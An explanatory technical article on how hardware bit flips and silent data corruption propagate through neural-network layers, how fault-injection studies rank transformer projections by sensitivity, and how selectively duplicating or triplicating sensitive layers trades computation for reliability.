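# Protecting fault-sensitive neural-network layers in software, the operating system and hardware

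## What happens when hardware makes an error inside a layer?

A neural network runs as a long series of multiplications and additions on stored numbers. Chips occasionally compute or store a wrong number without reporting an error. Most of these errors disappear in later calculations, but some lead to a wrong label on an image or a wrong figure in a language model's answer. How often that happens depends on the layer where the error occurs. A layer is fault-sensitive if an error there is much more likely than an error elsewhere to make the output wrong. Once engineers have identified these layers, they can protect them by computing them twice, limiting their values to a known range, verifying their sums, keeping their weights in more reliable memory, or hardening the circuits that run them.

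### Layers and the parts of a transformer block

A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of stored numbers, the weights. In matrix form this is Y = XW, where each row of X holds the numbers for one input item, and each entry of Y is a sum of products, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, over one row of X and one column of W. The results, called activations, then go through a simple function. In image networks this is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a pooling step may follow that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out that convolution, the main operation of image networks, also amounts to a matrix multiplication. For large language models, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites figures showing that matrix multiplications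 take 42.8% to 96.6% of running time.

A large language model is a stack of nearly identical transformer blocks. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the stack as a vector of a few thousand numbers. The first half of a block is attention. Three weight matrices, called the query, key and value projections, each turn a token's vector into a new one. The product of one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value vector to mix in, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, transforms the mixture. The second half is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Its up projection widens the vector, a simple function acts on the result, and its down projection narrows it again. Many models also have a gate projection beside the up projection. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) examined models including Phi-3.5-mini, whose combined gate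 and up projection turns a vector of 3,072 numbers into one of 16,384.

A normalisation step before each half of a block rescales the vector to a standard size. A residual connection adds the output of each half to the vector that entered it, so the block's output is its original input vector plus the outputs of both halves.

### Three kinds of fault

A fault is a physical malfunction, and an error is the wrong value that results from it. A transient fault happens once and leaves the circuit undamaged, so the next calculation comes out right. For example, a particle from cosmic radiation can strike a circuit and flip a bit. Engineers call the resulting wrong value a soft error.

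Intermittent faults come and go. One cause is increased electrical resistance (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025, *ML Accelerator Reliability*). *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a partly degraded transistor or wire delays a signal, which at certain voltages or clock speeds arrives too late, so the circuit captures a wrong value. A manufacturing defect or years of wear can cause a permanent fault that leaves a point in a circuit stuck at 0 or 1. The results are still right whenever the correct value happens to match the stuck value.

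Older research dealt mostly with soft errors, but defective chips now seem to be the larger problem in data centres. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors in the past. Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens, cautions on the blog Computer Architecture Today that "one in a thousand" counts chips with a defect. A defect does harm only when a program uses the faulty unit under conditions in which the defect is active, so the figure does not give the number of wrong results per hour, which nobody knows.

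### Why error-correcting memory does not cover arithmetic

Error-correcting code (ECC) relies on the fact that data should come out of memory exactly as it went in. The memory stores a few extra bits calculated from the data and checks them when the data is read. Altenbernd and colleagues note that the usual kind of ECC corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. Three or more can go undetected.

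A multiplier has no stored correct answer to check its output against. If it outputs a wrong product, the memory stores that product with valid check bits. A transient error of this kind also leaves no trace in the hardware, so *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of errors in language-model training, treats arithmetic errors as harder to detect than storage errors.

Many studies therefore assume that memory is safe and inject errors only into arithmetic. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) make this assumption for main memory, caches and registers in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. The assumption is somewhat generous, because not every GPU or on-chip store has full ECC, as Huang and colleagues observe. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) instead flip two bits in one weight, because a code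 that corrects single errors cannot repair a double error. A code that also detects double errors would still report it, so their experiments describe memory with weaker protection or none.

Memory errors also last longer than arithmetic errors. A wrong value in an arithmetic unit usually affects one calculation, while a wrong weight in memory affects every calculation that uses it until it is overwritten or reloaded. Huang and colleagues measured the difference on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by flipping one bit while a model processed its prompt. Average accuracy over three models fell from 42.43% to 40.18% when the flipped bit was in an activation and to 38.23% when it was in a weight.

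### One flipped bit

How much a flipped bit changes a number depends on the bit's position. The float16 format has 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. An ordinary positive number with exponent field e and fraction field f has the value 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024). The bfloat16 format has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, and the value is 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128). It has a far wider range than float16 but less precision. The number 0.5 is 2^(−1), so its exponent field is 14 in float16 and 126 in bfloat16, and its fraction field is zero in both.

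| Format | Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | none | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| float16 | lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| float16 | top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| bfloat16 | none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| bfloat16 | top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 2^16 in float16 and by 2^128 in bfloat16. Most values inside a network are close to zero, where this bit is 0, so a flip makes them enormous. For numbers from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent with ones, which both formats reserve for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result). In numbers of 2 or more the bit is already 1, and flipping it to 0 is much milder because it shrinks the number to almost zero.

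Experiments agree with the arithmetic. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of a float16 activation in Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing gets about half right, dropped from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flips at the other positions left accuracy above 80%. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors during bfloat16 training and saw measurable effects only from exponent bits.

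It is less clear which format is safer overall. Huang and colleagues rank bfloat16 as the most vulnerable of the formats they tried for running a finished model, as the table would suggest. Tyagi and colleagues rank it as safer than float16 for training, because the final quality of their models varied less. But that comparison leaves out runs that crashed, and with their smaller model 26.9% of the bfloat16 runs crashed, against 16.7% of the float16 runs.

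Treating a hardware error as a single flipped bit is a simplification. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. About half of the resulting wrong values were zeros. Among the rest, single-bit flips made up less than 40%, and exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits. Infinities and NaNs accounted for only 1.01% of all wrong values, so a check for those alone would miss nearly all of them. Results from random single-bit flips are therefore a guide to what a network tolerates, but they don't predict how often a particular defective chip will make its answer wrong.

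### From the wrong number to the wrong answer

Suppose the 0.5 was an activation and has become 32,768. The next layer multiplies it by a row of weights and adds one product to each output for that input item. With a weight of 0.02, the output moves by about 655. If the outputs are normally around 1, the wrong number now determines nearly all of them. ReLU sets the outputs that the error pushed below zero to zero, but the large positive ones pass to the following layer, where each again affects every output. The final layer of an image classifier then gives the highest score to whichever label the inflated values happen to raise most.

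The small error goes through the same steps. Multiplying its deviation of 0.0005 by 0.02 changes an output by only 0.00001. Float16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart just below 1 and 0.001 apart just above it, so rounding usually removes the change.

In a transformer, normalisation limits the size of a large error but also shrinks the correct values. For example, a vector might hold 4,096 numbers, all around 1 except for a wrong entry of 32,768. A common form of normalisation divides every entry by the root mean square, here about 512. This reduces the wrong entry to 64 and the others to roughly 0.002, so the next matrix receives almost nothing of what the vector held before the error. The residual connection carries the unnormalised vector forward. Attention can spread the damage from one token to later ones, through the keys and values that the model computes from the damaged vector and keeps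 in memory. A wrong weight can affect every token even without attention, because the layer applies the same weight to all of them.

An error can also make a value overflow to infinity. Doubling 32,768 is enough in float16, as is doubling 1.7 × 10^38 in bfloat16. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is NaN. Meta describes how one NaN in a training run can spread this way from a single accelerator until the whole cluster halts.

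### Masked, silent or reported

*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping training runs going through hardware failures, distinguishes three outcomes of an error that reaches the software. If the output is still correct, the error is masked. If the program finishes normally with a wrong result, the error has caused silent data corruption (SDC). The third outcome is that the program crashes or hangs. Hardware engineers group crashes with errors that the chip detects and reports but cannot repair. These failures delay the job, but the operator knows that something went wrong and can run it again.

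Whether an error is masked or silent depends on what a study counts as wrong, so percentages from studies with different criteria are not comparable. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in any output token, even one that leaves the meaning intact. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) studies image classifiers and mainly counts changes in the top-ranked label, as when an error made a network label a truck as a bird. For a network that outputs a quantity, a study has to set a threshold between harmless and harmful changes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one error changed a car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, which is wrong by any reasonable threshold.

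An error is called "silent" when the hardware doesn't report it, though a person may still see at once that the output is broken. Rubey and colleagues ran faulty agents, some of which repeated a single token until they reached the length limit. Others stayed fluent and issued a valid command with a wrong number in it, which is much harder to catch.

### Failure rates and the cost of protecting everything

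Safety engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. At that rate, one chip running continuously would fail about once every 11,400 years, and a million cars on the road at once, each with one such chip, would have a failure about every 100 hours. The limit covers the entire chip, of which the neural-network accelerator is only a part.

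Li and colleagues calculate the rate of each component as

FIT = raw fault rate × size × probability that a fault causes SDC

and add up the components. They estimate a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for a 16-nanometre chip. An unprotected buffer of one megabyte (eight megabits) would then suffer faults at about 164 FIT, and if one in ten changed the label, that buffer alone would exceed the limit at 16 FIT. The last factor is the one that depends on the network and the layer. The method suits soft errors, whose raw rate laboratories can measure with particle beams. For defective chips there is no comparable figure to start from.

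The traditional remedy is to repeat every computation. According to Tung and colleagues, running it twice and comparing the results detects an error but takes twice the resources, while running it three times and taking a majority vote corrects the error but takes three times the resources. Either is rarely practical in a car. Chen and colleagues cite an object detector that takes 25.5 milliseconds per camera frame and a requirement to process a frame every 33 milliseconds, so any protection must add less than 30% to the detector's running time.

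Duplicating every computation would also mostly flag errors that do no harm. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, Li and colleagues found that ReLU and pooling masked 84% of the injected errors before they reached the last layer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, only 0.38% of errors in the arithmetic units changed the top label. Language models also mask many errors. With two flipped bits in a random weight, the main model that Rubey and colleagues tested still got 71.4% of its smart-home tasks exactly right, compared with 75.6% without the fault. According to Liu and colleagues, severe failures in most networks come from only a fraction of the neurons, and protecting that fraction could add far less overhead than duplicating the whole network.

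## How is a layer found to be fault-sensitive, and do the rankings agree?

Engineers find sensitive layers by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value in a running network and check how the output changes. Published rankings for large language models agree that the down projection is sensitive, but they differ on several other layers in a transformer block and on whether early or late blocks are more sensitive.

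### A fault-injection campaign step by step

A campaign consists of many runs, usually with a single error in each.

1. The researchers run the model without errors and keep its answer. Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, so Huang and colleagues made theirs always take the highest-scoring token. Any difference in a later run then comes from the injected error.
2. They choose a site at random: a block, a layer in it, one number in that layer, and one or more bits of that number.
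3. They choose a moment, which can fall while the model processes the prompt, while it produces the first token of its answer, or later.
4. They run the model again. A hook, a small function that the software calls before or after a layer, flips the bit. To imitate an arithmetic error the hook changes the layer's result, and to imitate a memory error it changes a weight before the layer uses it.
5. They compare the answers. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, counted "There are 4 people" as wrong if there were five, but accepted "The number of people is 5" in place of "There are 5 people".
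6. They restore the original value and go back to step 2.

When an error occurs can matter as much as where. Huang and colleagues injected arithmetic errors into Phi-3.5-mini as it answered the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Accuracy fell from 84.00% to 82.71% for errors during the prompt and to 79.35% for errors during the first token. Later errors did not change accuracy, because the first token had already given the answer. Sun and colleagues found errors during the first token almost harmless once they had replaced any NaNs, but their models wrote free-form answers, which often begin with a word such as "the".

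If a fraction p of n runs goes wrong, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Sun and colleagues injected 500 faults for each of 50 prompts, for a total of 25,000 runs. If 2% of those runs go wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.8% to 2.2%. With only 500 runs it would be 0.8% to 3.2%, too wide to tell a layer at 2% from one at 1%. The interval is a poor guide to other prompts, because all the runs share the same 50, and the researchers picked only prompts that every model answered correctly when no faults were injected.

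Experiments also need many repeats because severe failures can be rare. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three in 10,000. Over 500 trials, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) mostly stayed near normal, but it exceeded 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. At that frequency, ten trials would all stay at or below 100 more than half the time.

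Testing every combination of layers is impractical. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, considered how to find the five most fragile layers of a 153-layer network. Trying every set of five, at 20 seconds per set, would take about 420 years. Testing each layer alone would take 51 minutes, but it would not show how the layers' effects combine. The paper also cites contradictory results from earlier campaigns. One group reported that resilience varied up to 2,781-fold between layers, while another, which chose its errors by a different statistical method, reached a different conclusion.

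### Chance of harm and share of harm

A layer can be sensitive because each error in it is likely to do harm, or it can cause much of the total harm simply because many errors strike it. The two are related by

share of harm = (errors striking the layer × chance that one does harm) ÷ (the same product, summed over all layers).

For arithmetic errors, the number of strikes grows with the amount of calculation, and for memory errors, with the number of stored bits and how long they stay in memory.

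In Phi-3.5-mini, for example, the combined gate and up projection does 3,072 × 16,384 multiplications per token, about 50 million. The model then multiplies the gate half of the result by the up half, which leaves 8,192 numbers for the down projection. That layer therefore does 8,192 × 3,072 multiplications, about 25 million. Random arithmetic errors should strike the gate and up projection twice as often as the down projection, so the down projection would cause more harm overall only if an error there were more than twice as likely to do harm.

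Huang and colleagues put an error into the chosen layer in every run, so they measured the chance that an error there causes harm. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, came closer to measuring each part's share of the total harm. They injected errors at a fixed rate per operation into transformers that classify images, and calculated how much accuracy recovered when one part was kept free of errors. The MLP, which does many of the operations, was the most fragile part.

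Sun and colleagues protected every layer except one, injected errors everywhere, and counted the wrong answers that remained. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, 0.29% to 0.38% of answers were wrong when the query projection, the key projection or the first MLP matrix was unprotected. Leaving the value projection, the output projection or the second MLP matrix unprotected raised the figure to between 0.75% and 1.82%. These percentages depend on how often an error lands in the unprotected layer and on whether the protection in later layers catches it, so a low percentage can partly reflect that protection.

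### Tensors, instructions and circuits

Most fault-injection experiments flip bits in tensors, the arrays that hold a network's weights and activations. This is fast and works with any model, but it simulates only errors in those values. A GPU also calculates memory addresses, and an error in an address can make the program fetch the wrong data or crash.

Chai and colleagues captured such errors by flipping bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions use. Across six small models, a single flipped bit crashed the run or changed its output 21.7% of the time on average. Of 200 silent errors they examined, in which the output changed without a crash, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one case the GPU calculated the right value but stored it in the wrong place. Most of the crashes came from illegal memory accesses. The method was too slow for whole datasets,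 so the researchers tested single examples. One passage in a summarisation test took trillions of instructions.

Simulating the circuits shows which wrong values a fault in a particular gate produces, but it is even slower. Manufacturers also keep the designs of their newest GPUs secret, so simulators have to model older ones, according to Chai and colleagues. Layer rankings based on bit flips may not hold for a defective chip, because a layer that is sensitive to huge values might tolerate zeros, which were common in the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues.

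### Three rankings and three explanations

Three studies have ranked the layers inside a language model's transformer blocks by flipping bits in tensors. One is ReaLM, a 2025 paper by Xie and colleagues on protecting language-model accelerators.

| | ReaLM | Huang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT and Llama models | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 7B | seven models, including OPT, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Qwen2 |
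| Number format | 8-bit integers | float16 | mainly float16 |
| Errors | flipped bits in matrix-multiplication results, at varying rates | one flipped bit per run; layers compared in the last block only | one or two flipped bits in one result per run |
| Most sensitive | output and down projections | down projection | value, output, up and down projections |
| Explanation | normalisation follows | the layer narrows the vector | no scaling or activation function before the next matrix |

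Xie and colleagues attribute the fault sensitivity of the output and down projections to the normalisation step. The results of these projections are added to the residual connection and then pass through normalisation, where one huge value distorts all the correct ones.

Huang and colleagues found that one flipped bit in the down projection of the last block lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7 points in Phi and by about 10 in DeepSeek and Gemma. The combined gate and up projection was the most resistant layer. They argue that the change in width explains the difference, because widening a vector spreads an error over more numbers and averages it out, while narrowing the vector concentrates it.

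This explanation fits poorly with their method. They imitate an arithmetic error by flipping a bit in a layer's result, after the layer has narrowed the vector. The down projection is also the last matrix in the last block, so very little calculation remains that could mask the error. Its position might explain the result as well as its shape does.

Sun and colleagues distinguish flips that produce NaN from flips that produce enormous values. Their protection replaces NaN with zero, which does little harm because the residual connection still carries the original vector forward. In OPT-6.7B, the query, key and first MLP layers often produce values between 1 and 2 in size, which a flip of the top exponent bit can turn into NaN. The value, output and second MLP layers mostly produce values closer to zero, which the same flip makes enormous. From this they derived a rule that identifies critical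 layers, meaning those that need protection when the others have it, without experiments. A layer is critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next matrix. If NaNs were not replaced, the layers prone to them would appear much more sensitive to faults.

### The rules applied to one Llama block

In Llama 2 7B, each token's vector has 4,096 numbers. The query, key, value and output projections keep that width, the gate and up projections each widen it to 11,008, and the down projection returns it to 4,096.

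| Projection | Followed by normalisation? | Change in width | Critical by the FT2 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key | no | none | no, scaling follows |
| Value | no | none | yes |
| Output | yes | none | yes |
| Gate | no | wider | no, an activation function follows |
| Up | no | wider | yes |
| Down | yes | narrower | yes |

Under all three rules, the down projection is sensitive and the gate projection is resistant. The output projection is sensitive under two of them, and Huang and colleagues would also protect it because it doesn't widen the vector.

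The clearest conflict is over the up projection. Huang and colleagues tested it together with the gate projection in Phi, so their result doesn't isolate it. Sun and colleagues observed that an existing protection worked poorly on Llama 2 and two Qwen2 models, and they blame this on the protection not covering the up projection. But the protection also leaves out the value projection, and they don't list Vicuna, which has the same architecture as Llama 2, among the models with poor results.

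The width rule depends on how programmers store the matrices. Phi stores its query, key and value projections as one matrix, which turns 3,072 numbers into 9,216 and so counts as widening. If the same calculation were split into three matrices, each would output 3,072 numbers and none would count as widening.

The FT2 rule works only if normalisation doesn't count as scaling, because normalisation comes between the output projection and the next matrix. The scaling inside attention does count, but it is rather weak. In Llama 2 7B it divides by about 11, so an error of 32,768 would still be about 2,900. The softmax function that follows limits errors much more, because it turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1. A wrong query can make the model attend to the wrong token, but the result is still a mixture of ordinary value vectors. Xue and colleagues give the same reason for the resilience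 of attention in image transformers. Softmax does not put this limit on an error in a value vector.

In Llama, the activation function after the gate projection (SiLU) limits the effect of faults only half the time, because it turns large negative numbers into almost zero but leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

Most of the table would fit a simpler rule, that a layer is sensitive if nothing limits the size of an error before it reaches the residual connection. The number format could then explain why ReaLM does not count the value and up projections as sensitive. Hardware that uses 8-bit integers has to convert a result back to 8 bits before the next multiplication, and if the range is fixed in advance, the conversion clips any larger value. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the same campaign on one model in both formats.

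### Early or late blocks

Xie and colleagues found earlier blocks more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy staying stable unless the error was in one of the last three or four blocks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with an error in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with an error in any of the last three. This difference of one or two points is much smaller than the differences between layers within a block.

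Both patterns are plausible. An early error has more layers in which to spread, and a late error has fewer layers left to mask it. Which effect dominates could depend on the experiment:

- Huang and colleagues injected errors while the model was processing only the last token of the prompt. An early error then has no later prompt tokens to spread to. If errors strike while the model processes a whole text, attention can carry them from one token to many others.
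- They injected one error per run, whereas Xie and colleagues varied how often errors occurred. With many errors, damage from early blocks can add up on its way through the model.
- They kept the layer type and the bit position fixed, so the pattern they found might belong to that particular choice.
- The number formats differ, and with them the largest possible error.

In the instruction-level experiments by Chai and colleagues, the position of the weakest blocks varied between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first block stood out, with an error rate close to 30%. GPT-2 had weak blocks near both ends, at positions 0–1 and 9–10 of 12. In the two Qwen3 models, which have 28 blocks, the weakest were blocks 18 and 24. Some of the smaller peaks may be noise, because 5,000 injections spread over the 36 blocks of GPT2-large leave only about 139 per block. At a true error rate of 10%, that gives a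 margin of about five percentage points either way. The error rate of the first block of Llama 3.2 3B is far outside such a margin.

The study also does not confirm or refute the rankings within a block, since it reports attention and the MLP only as wholes. When an error visibly changed the result of either part, the final output was wrong roughly 3% to 6% of the time. For normalisation the figure was generally below 2%, though Huang and colleagues had found normalisation only moderately resistant. The weakest component was the output head, which the tensor-level rankings leave out. This final matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of visible errors there changed the output. Nothing after the head can mask an error, and one inflated score is enough to select the wrong token. All these percentages count any changed token as a wrong output.

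### Expert routers and the key-value cache

Some language models replace the single MLP in each block with several, called experts, and a small router layer picks a few of them for each token. Huang and colleagues describe the router as highly sensitive, but it holds less than 0.1% of the model's weights, so a random memory error rarely hits it.

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, flipped two bits in router weights while a model translated German into English. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and at least one output token also changed in 47.4% of those, or about 37% of all runs. Yet the two standard scores for translation quality fell by only about 2%. Router errors therefore do little harm to a translation on average, but changed tokens might do more harm to a program or a calculation.

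The key-value cache is the memory in which a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. Huang and colleagues found it more resilient than the weights. On average, a flipped bit in the cache reduced accuracy on ARC by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi. Keys and values were about equally sensitive, but layers differed widely. In Phi, accuracy fell from 85.20% without errors to 82.50% with errors in the cache of layer 8, and to 73.33% with errors in the cache of layer 9. Depth alone can't explain such a large difference between adjacent layers, and the researchers suspect that some layers collect more of the context that later tokens need.

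### What "known to be sensitive" means

A sensitivity ranking applies only to the model, number format, type of error and definition of a wrong answer used to measure it. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 have nearly the same architecture, but Sun, Coalson and colleagues found that the weights and activations in their last down projections have very different distributions, so the same flipped bit changes those values by different amounts.

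For a Llama-style model in float16, the evidence is good enough to protect the down projection without further tests, and reasonably good for the output projection. Whether to protect the value and up projections is still an open question. Published results from another model are little more than a hint about which blocks, or which layers' caches, to examine.

Measuring the layer types directly is practical. Estimating an error rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 runs. Doing this for each of the seven projections in a Llama-style block, with errors spread over all blocks, takes about 66,500 runs. Huang and colleagues needed about 0.9 seconds per prompt with Phi on one A100 GPU. At that speed, the runs would take about 17 hours, and ranking each projection separately in all 32 blocks would take about 22 days.

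## What is gained by computing only the sensitive part twice or three times?

The most direct way to protect a sensitive layer is to repeat its calculation and check that the results agree. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole network, but it can only prevent harm from errors in that layer. According to published estimates, catching 90% of harmful errors in image networks takes 30% to 60% more computation. A newer method for language models repeats only one short step, the calculation of the answer's first token.

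### Duplication and triplication

With duplication, the system computes Y = XW twice and compares the results element by element. If they differ, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so the system discards both and computes the layer again. A transient error is very unlikely to recur in the same place, so the retry normally succeeds.

With triplication, the system compares the three copies of each number and keeps the value that at least two of them share. It needs no retry, so it suits systems that have no time to start again, but it always requires two extra computations instead of the one that duplication needs before any retry.

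Exact comparison works only if the arithmetic is repeatable. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of the additions, so both copies must add in the same order. Otherwise the comparison has to allow small differences and will miss small errors.

How often the system votes also matters. *R2F* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2021), a method for small AI processors in connected devices, distinguishes voting after every layer from voting on three complete runs. Suppose each layer of a 50-layer network has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong. A complete run then contains an error about 4.9% of the time, and at least two of three runs contain one about 0.7% of the time. Voting after every layer can fail only if two copies of the same layer go wrong, which happens about 0.015% of the time.

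### Repeating in time or in space

A chip can repeat a calculation in time, by using the same circuit again, or in space, by running the copies on separate circuits. Repeating in time needs no new hardware, but the layer takes two or three times as long. Xu and colleagues chose repetition in time because it works on existing chips. The accelerator runs three times, and the ordinary processor beside it does the voting. Repeating in space adds little delay but takes more chip area and energy. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's self-driving computer, which carries two complete chips.

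Running a layer twice on the same hardware catches a fault only if the fault has gone by the second run. Suppose a multiplier has an output bit stuck at 1. With the same inputs, both runs produce the same wrong product, so comparing them reveals no difference. A third run on that multiplier would repeat the error, and a majority vote would accept it. An intermittent fault is detected only if it affects one run and not the other. To catch such faults, the second copy has to run on a different unit, or the software has to rearrange the work so that each product is computed on a different multiplier. This is a serious limitation in data centres, where defective chips now seem to be a larger problem than particle strikes.

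Shared data causes the same problem. If both copies read the same wrong weight or input, their results will match but be wrong.

### Choosing what to repeat

Let part i of a network cause a share eᵢ of the harmful errors and take a share cᵢ of the computation. The task is to choose the set S of parts that makes

Σ eᵢ (over S) as large as possible, while Σ cᵢ (over S) ≤ B,

where B is the extra computation that the system can afford. Triplication costs 2cᵢ per part instead of cᵢ. If repetition catches every error in the chosen parts, the remaining harm is 1 − Σ eᵢ, and harmful errors become rarer by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − Σ eᵢ).

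In the following made-up network, layer A causes 60% of the harm and takes 15% of the computation.

| Duplicated | Share of harm added | Share of computation added | Total extra computation | Harm left | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 2.5-fold |
| A and B | 20% | 15% | 30% | 20% | 5-fold |
| A, B and C | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10-fold |
| everything | 10% | 50% | 100% | none | – |

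Each percentage point of extra computation removes 4 points of harm in layer A, about 1.3 in B, 0.5 in C and 0.2 in the rest. The improvement factor does not show this diminishing return. It doubles from A to B and again from B to C, even though each step removes less harm than the one before.

Soft errors in arithmetic occur in proportion to the amount of computation, so the ratio eᵢ/cᵢ is proportional to the chance that an error in part i does harm. Repeating the computation therefore gives the most protection for the added computation in the layers where a single error is most likely to do harm. How much the whole network benefits depends on how much of the total harm comes from errors in those layers.

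In Llama 2 7B, for example, the down projection does about 22% of the multiplications in a block's seven projections, so duplicating it adds about 22% to that arithmetic. If an error there were five times as likely to do harm as an error in the other six, the down projection would cause 59% of the harm, and duplicating it would reduce the harm by a factor of 2.4. If an error there were only twice as likely to do harm, the share would be 36% and the reduction a factor of 1.6.

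The formula assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each layer. Xu and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the network's accuracy with each candidate layer protected, keeping the best one, and then testing the remaining layers with that one already protected. They repeat this until they reach the limit on overhead, the extra computation that protection requires. For five layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, they report a time of about 64 minutes. But each step picks the layer with the largest gain in accuracy regardless of its overhead, so the method can choose one large layer when protecting two small ones would improve accuracy more within the same limit.

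### The first tests on whole layers

In 2018 two groups applied the idea to whole layers. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2018) used FPGAs, chips whose wiring is set by a configuration memory, in *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*. A particle that flips a bit in this memory changes the circuit, and the change lasts until the chip reloads its configuration. Repeating a calculation on the altered circuit would repeat the error, so they built three physical copies of a layer.

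Researchers injected about 13 million faults into their larger network, which classified handwritten digits and had only 1,848 weights. They found that the last layer was the most vulnerable and triplicated it. They then exposed the chip to a neutron beam for about 20 hours, equivalent to more than 2.5 million years of natural radiation. Triplicating that layer masked about 40% of the faults and made the circuit 8% larger.

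That 40% includes faults that would have changed the output scores without changing the digit. Errors that did change the digit fell by only 14%. Since two extra copies of the layer added 8% to the size of the original circuit, the layer must have taken up about 4% of it. A fault there was more than three times as likely as the average fault to change the digit, but the layer was so small that most of the faults that changed the digit occurred elsewhere.

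The group also tested a tiny network that classifies iris flowers. Triplicating its hidden layer masked 68% of faults and needed 45% more circuitry, while triplicating the whole network masked 94% and needed about 200% more. Three copies of the digit network would not fit on the chip.

Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018), in *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, studied YOLO, a network that finds objects such as pedestrians in camera images. They injected errors into each of its 32 layers and ranked the layers by

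number of instructions ÷ (running time × chance that an error reaches the output).

A layer's instruction count represents the overhead of duplicating it, and its running time represents how often errors strike it, so layers with a low value are the best candidates for duplication. Duplicating layers in this order could detect 90% of errors in instruction results with 57% overhead, or 80% with 45%. The researchers calculated these figures from measurements of single layers and did not test YOLO with duplicated layers.

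In tests on an older pedestrian detector that is not a neural network, duplicating only the critical calculations added 11.8% to the running time. Also duplicating and checking the values in memory raised the overhead to 84.8%. Selective duplication therefore adds much less running time if error-correcting code already protects the memory.

### Feature maps instead of layers

A convolutional layer contains many filters, which are small tables of weights. Each filter produces one feature map, a grid of activations showing where a certain pattern occurs in the image. HarDNN duplicates individual filters. It adds a copy of the filter to the layer, compares the two feature maps, and drops the extra one before the next layer uses the result. Duplicating single activations would be even more selective, but which activations matter changes when an object moves within the image.

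Mahmoud and colleagues calculated each feature map's contribution to wrong labels by multiplying its share of the arithmetic by the chance that an error in it would change the label. On average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the wrong labels. In SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, duplicating enough feature maps to catch 90% of the errors that would change the label took just under 30% more arithmetic.

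SqueezeNet was a favourable case. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues studied seven networks in a follow-up, *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, and found that 90% coverage took 62% more arithmetic on average. In MobileNet, 64% more arithmetic covered nearly 98% of the harm, so covering the last 2% would have taken another 36%. In both studies, the researchers chose the feature maps with the largest share of harm first, rather than those with the most harm per multiplication, so a different order might have needed less arithmetic.

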